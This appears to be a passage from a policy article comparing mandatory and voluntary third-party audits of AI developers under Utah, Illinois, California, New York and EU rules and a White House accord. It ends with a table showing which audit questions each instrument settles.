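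A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and the companies that most need outside scrutiny have the most reason not to volunteer. A law also protects careful companies from competitors that would skip the audit to save time and money. The accord's signatories partly accept the case for legislation, since they wrote that turning their commitments into law might make sense as the technology develops.

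Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said public support for mandatory audits seems strong there. He and his colleagues are considering whether to require them and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat in Congress, said both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. If he is right, the main disagreement is over who sets the standard and what happens to a company that fails.

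A weak statute could do less good than a strong voluntary agreement. If Illinois auditors only confirm that companies have the required documents, the public will learn less than it does from METR. Even so, the Illinois law gives the public a signed conclusion every year, which a company can't prevent by withdrawing its invitation. The public has never had that from these companies.

### Which questions are settled

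The table shows how fully each instrument answers the seven questions about outside work. It leaves out the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is rewriting, and the two California bills, which, as introduced, didn't require developers to be examined.

| Question | EU code | California and New York laws | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Partly: rules for good tests, but companies decide what risk is acceptable | No | Partly: required subjects, but companies set the thresholds | No |
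| Who sets the scope? | Partly: systemic risks, with exceptions | No | Yes: the law's framework and transparency duties | Partly: controls, monitoring and detection |
| What evidence can the examiner demand? | Partly: "appropriate" access | No | Partly: "reasonably necessary" materials | No |
| Who pays, and who can dismiss the examiner? | Partly: evaluators must be independent | No | Partly: no payment tied to results, but no rule on dismissal | No |
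| What conclusion does the examiner owe? | No | No | Yes: whether the company substantially complied | Partly: whether controls operate as intended |
| Who receives the report? | Yes: the AI Office | Partly: the public learns how far outsiders were involved | Yes: the company, then the state and public with redactions | Yes: a board committee |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Partly: the Commission can act under the AI Act | No | Partly: the attorney general can sue over violations | Partly: the company promises to fix problems |
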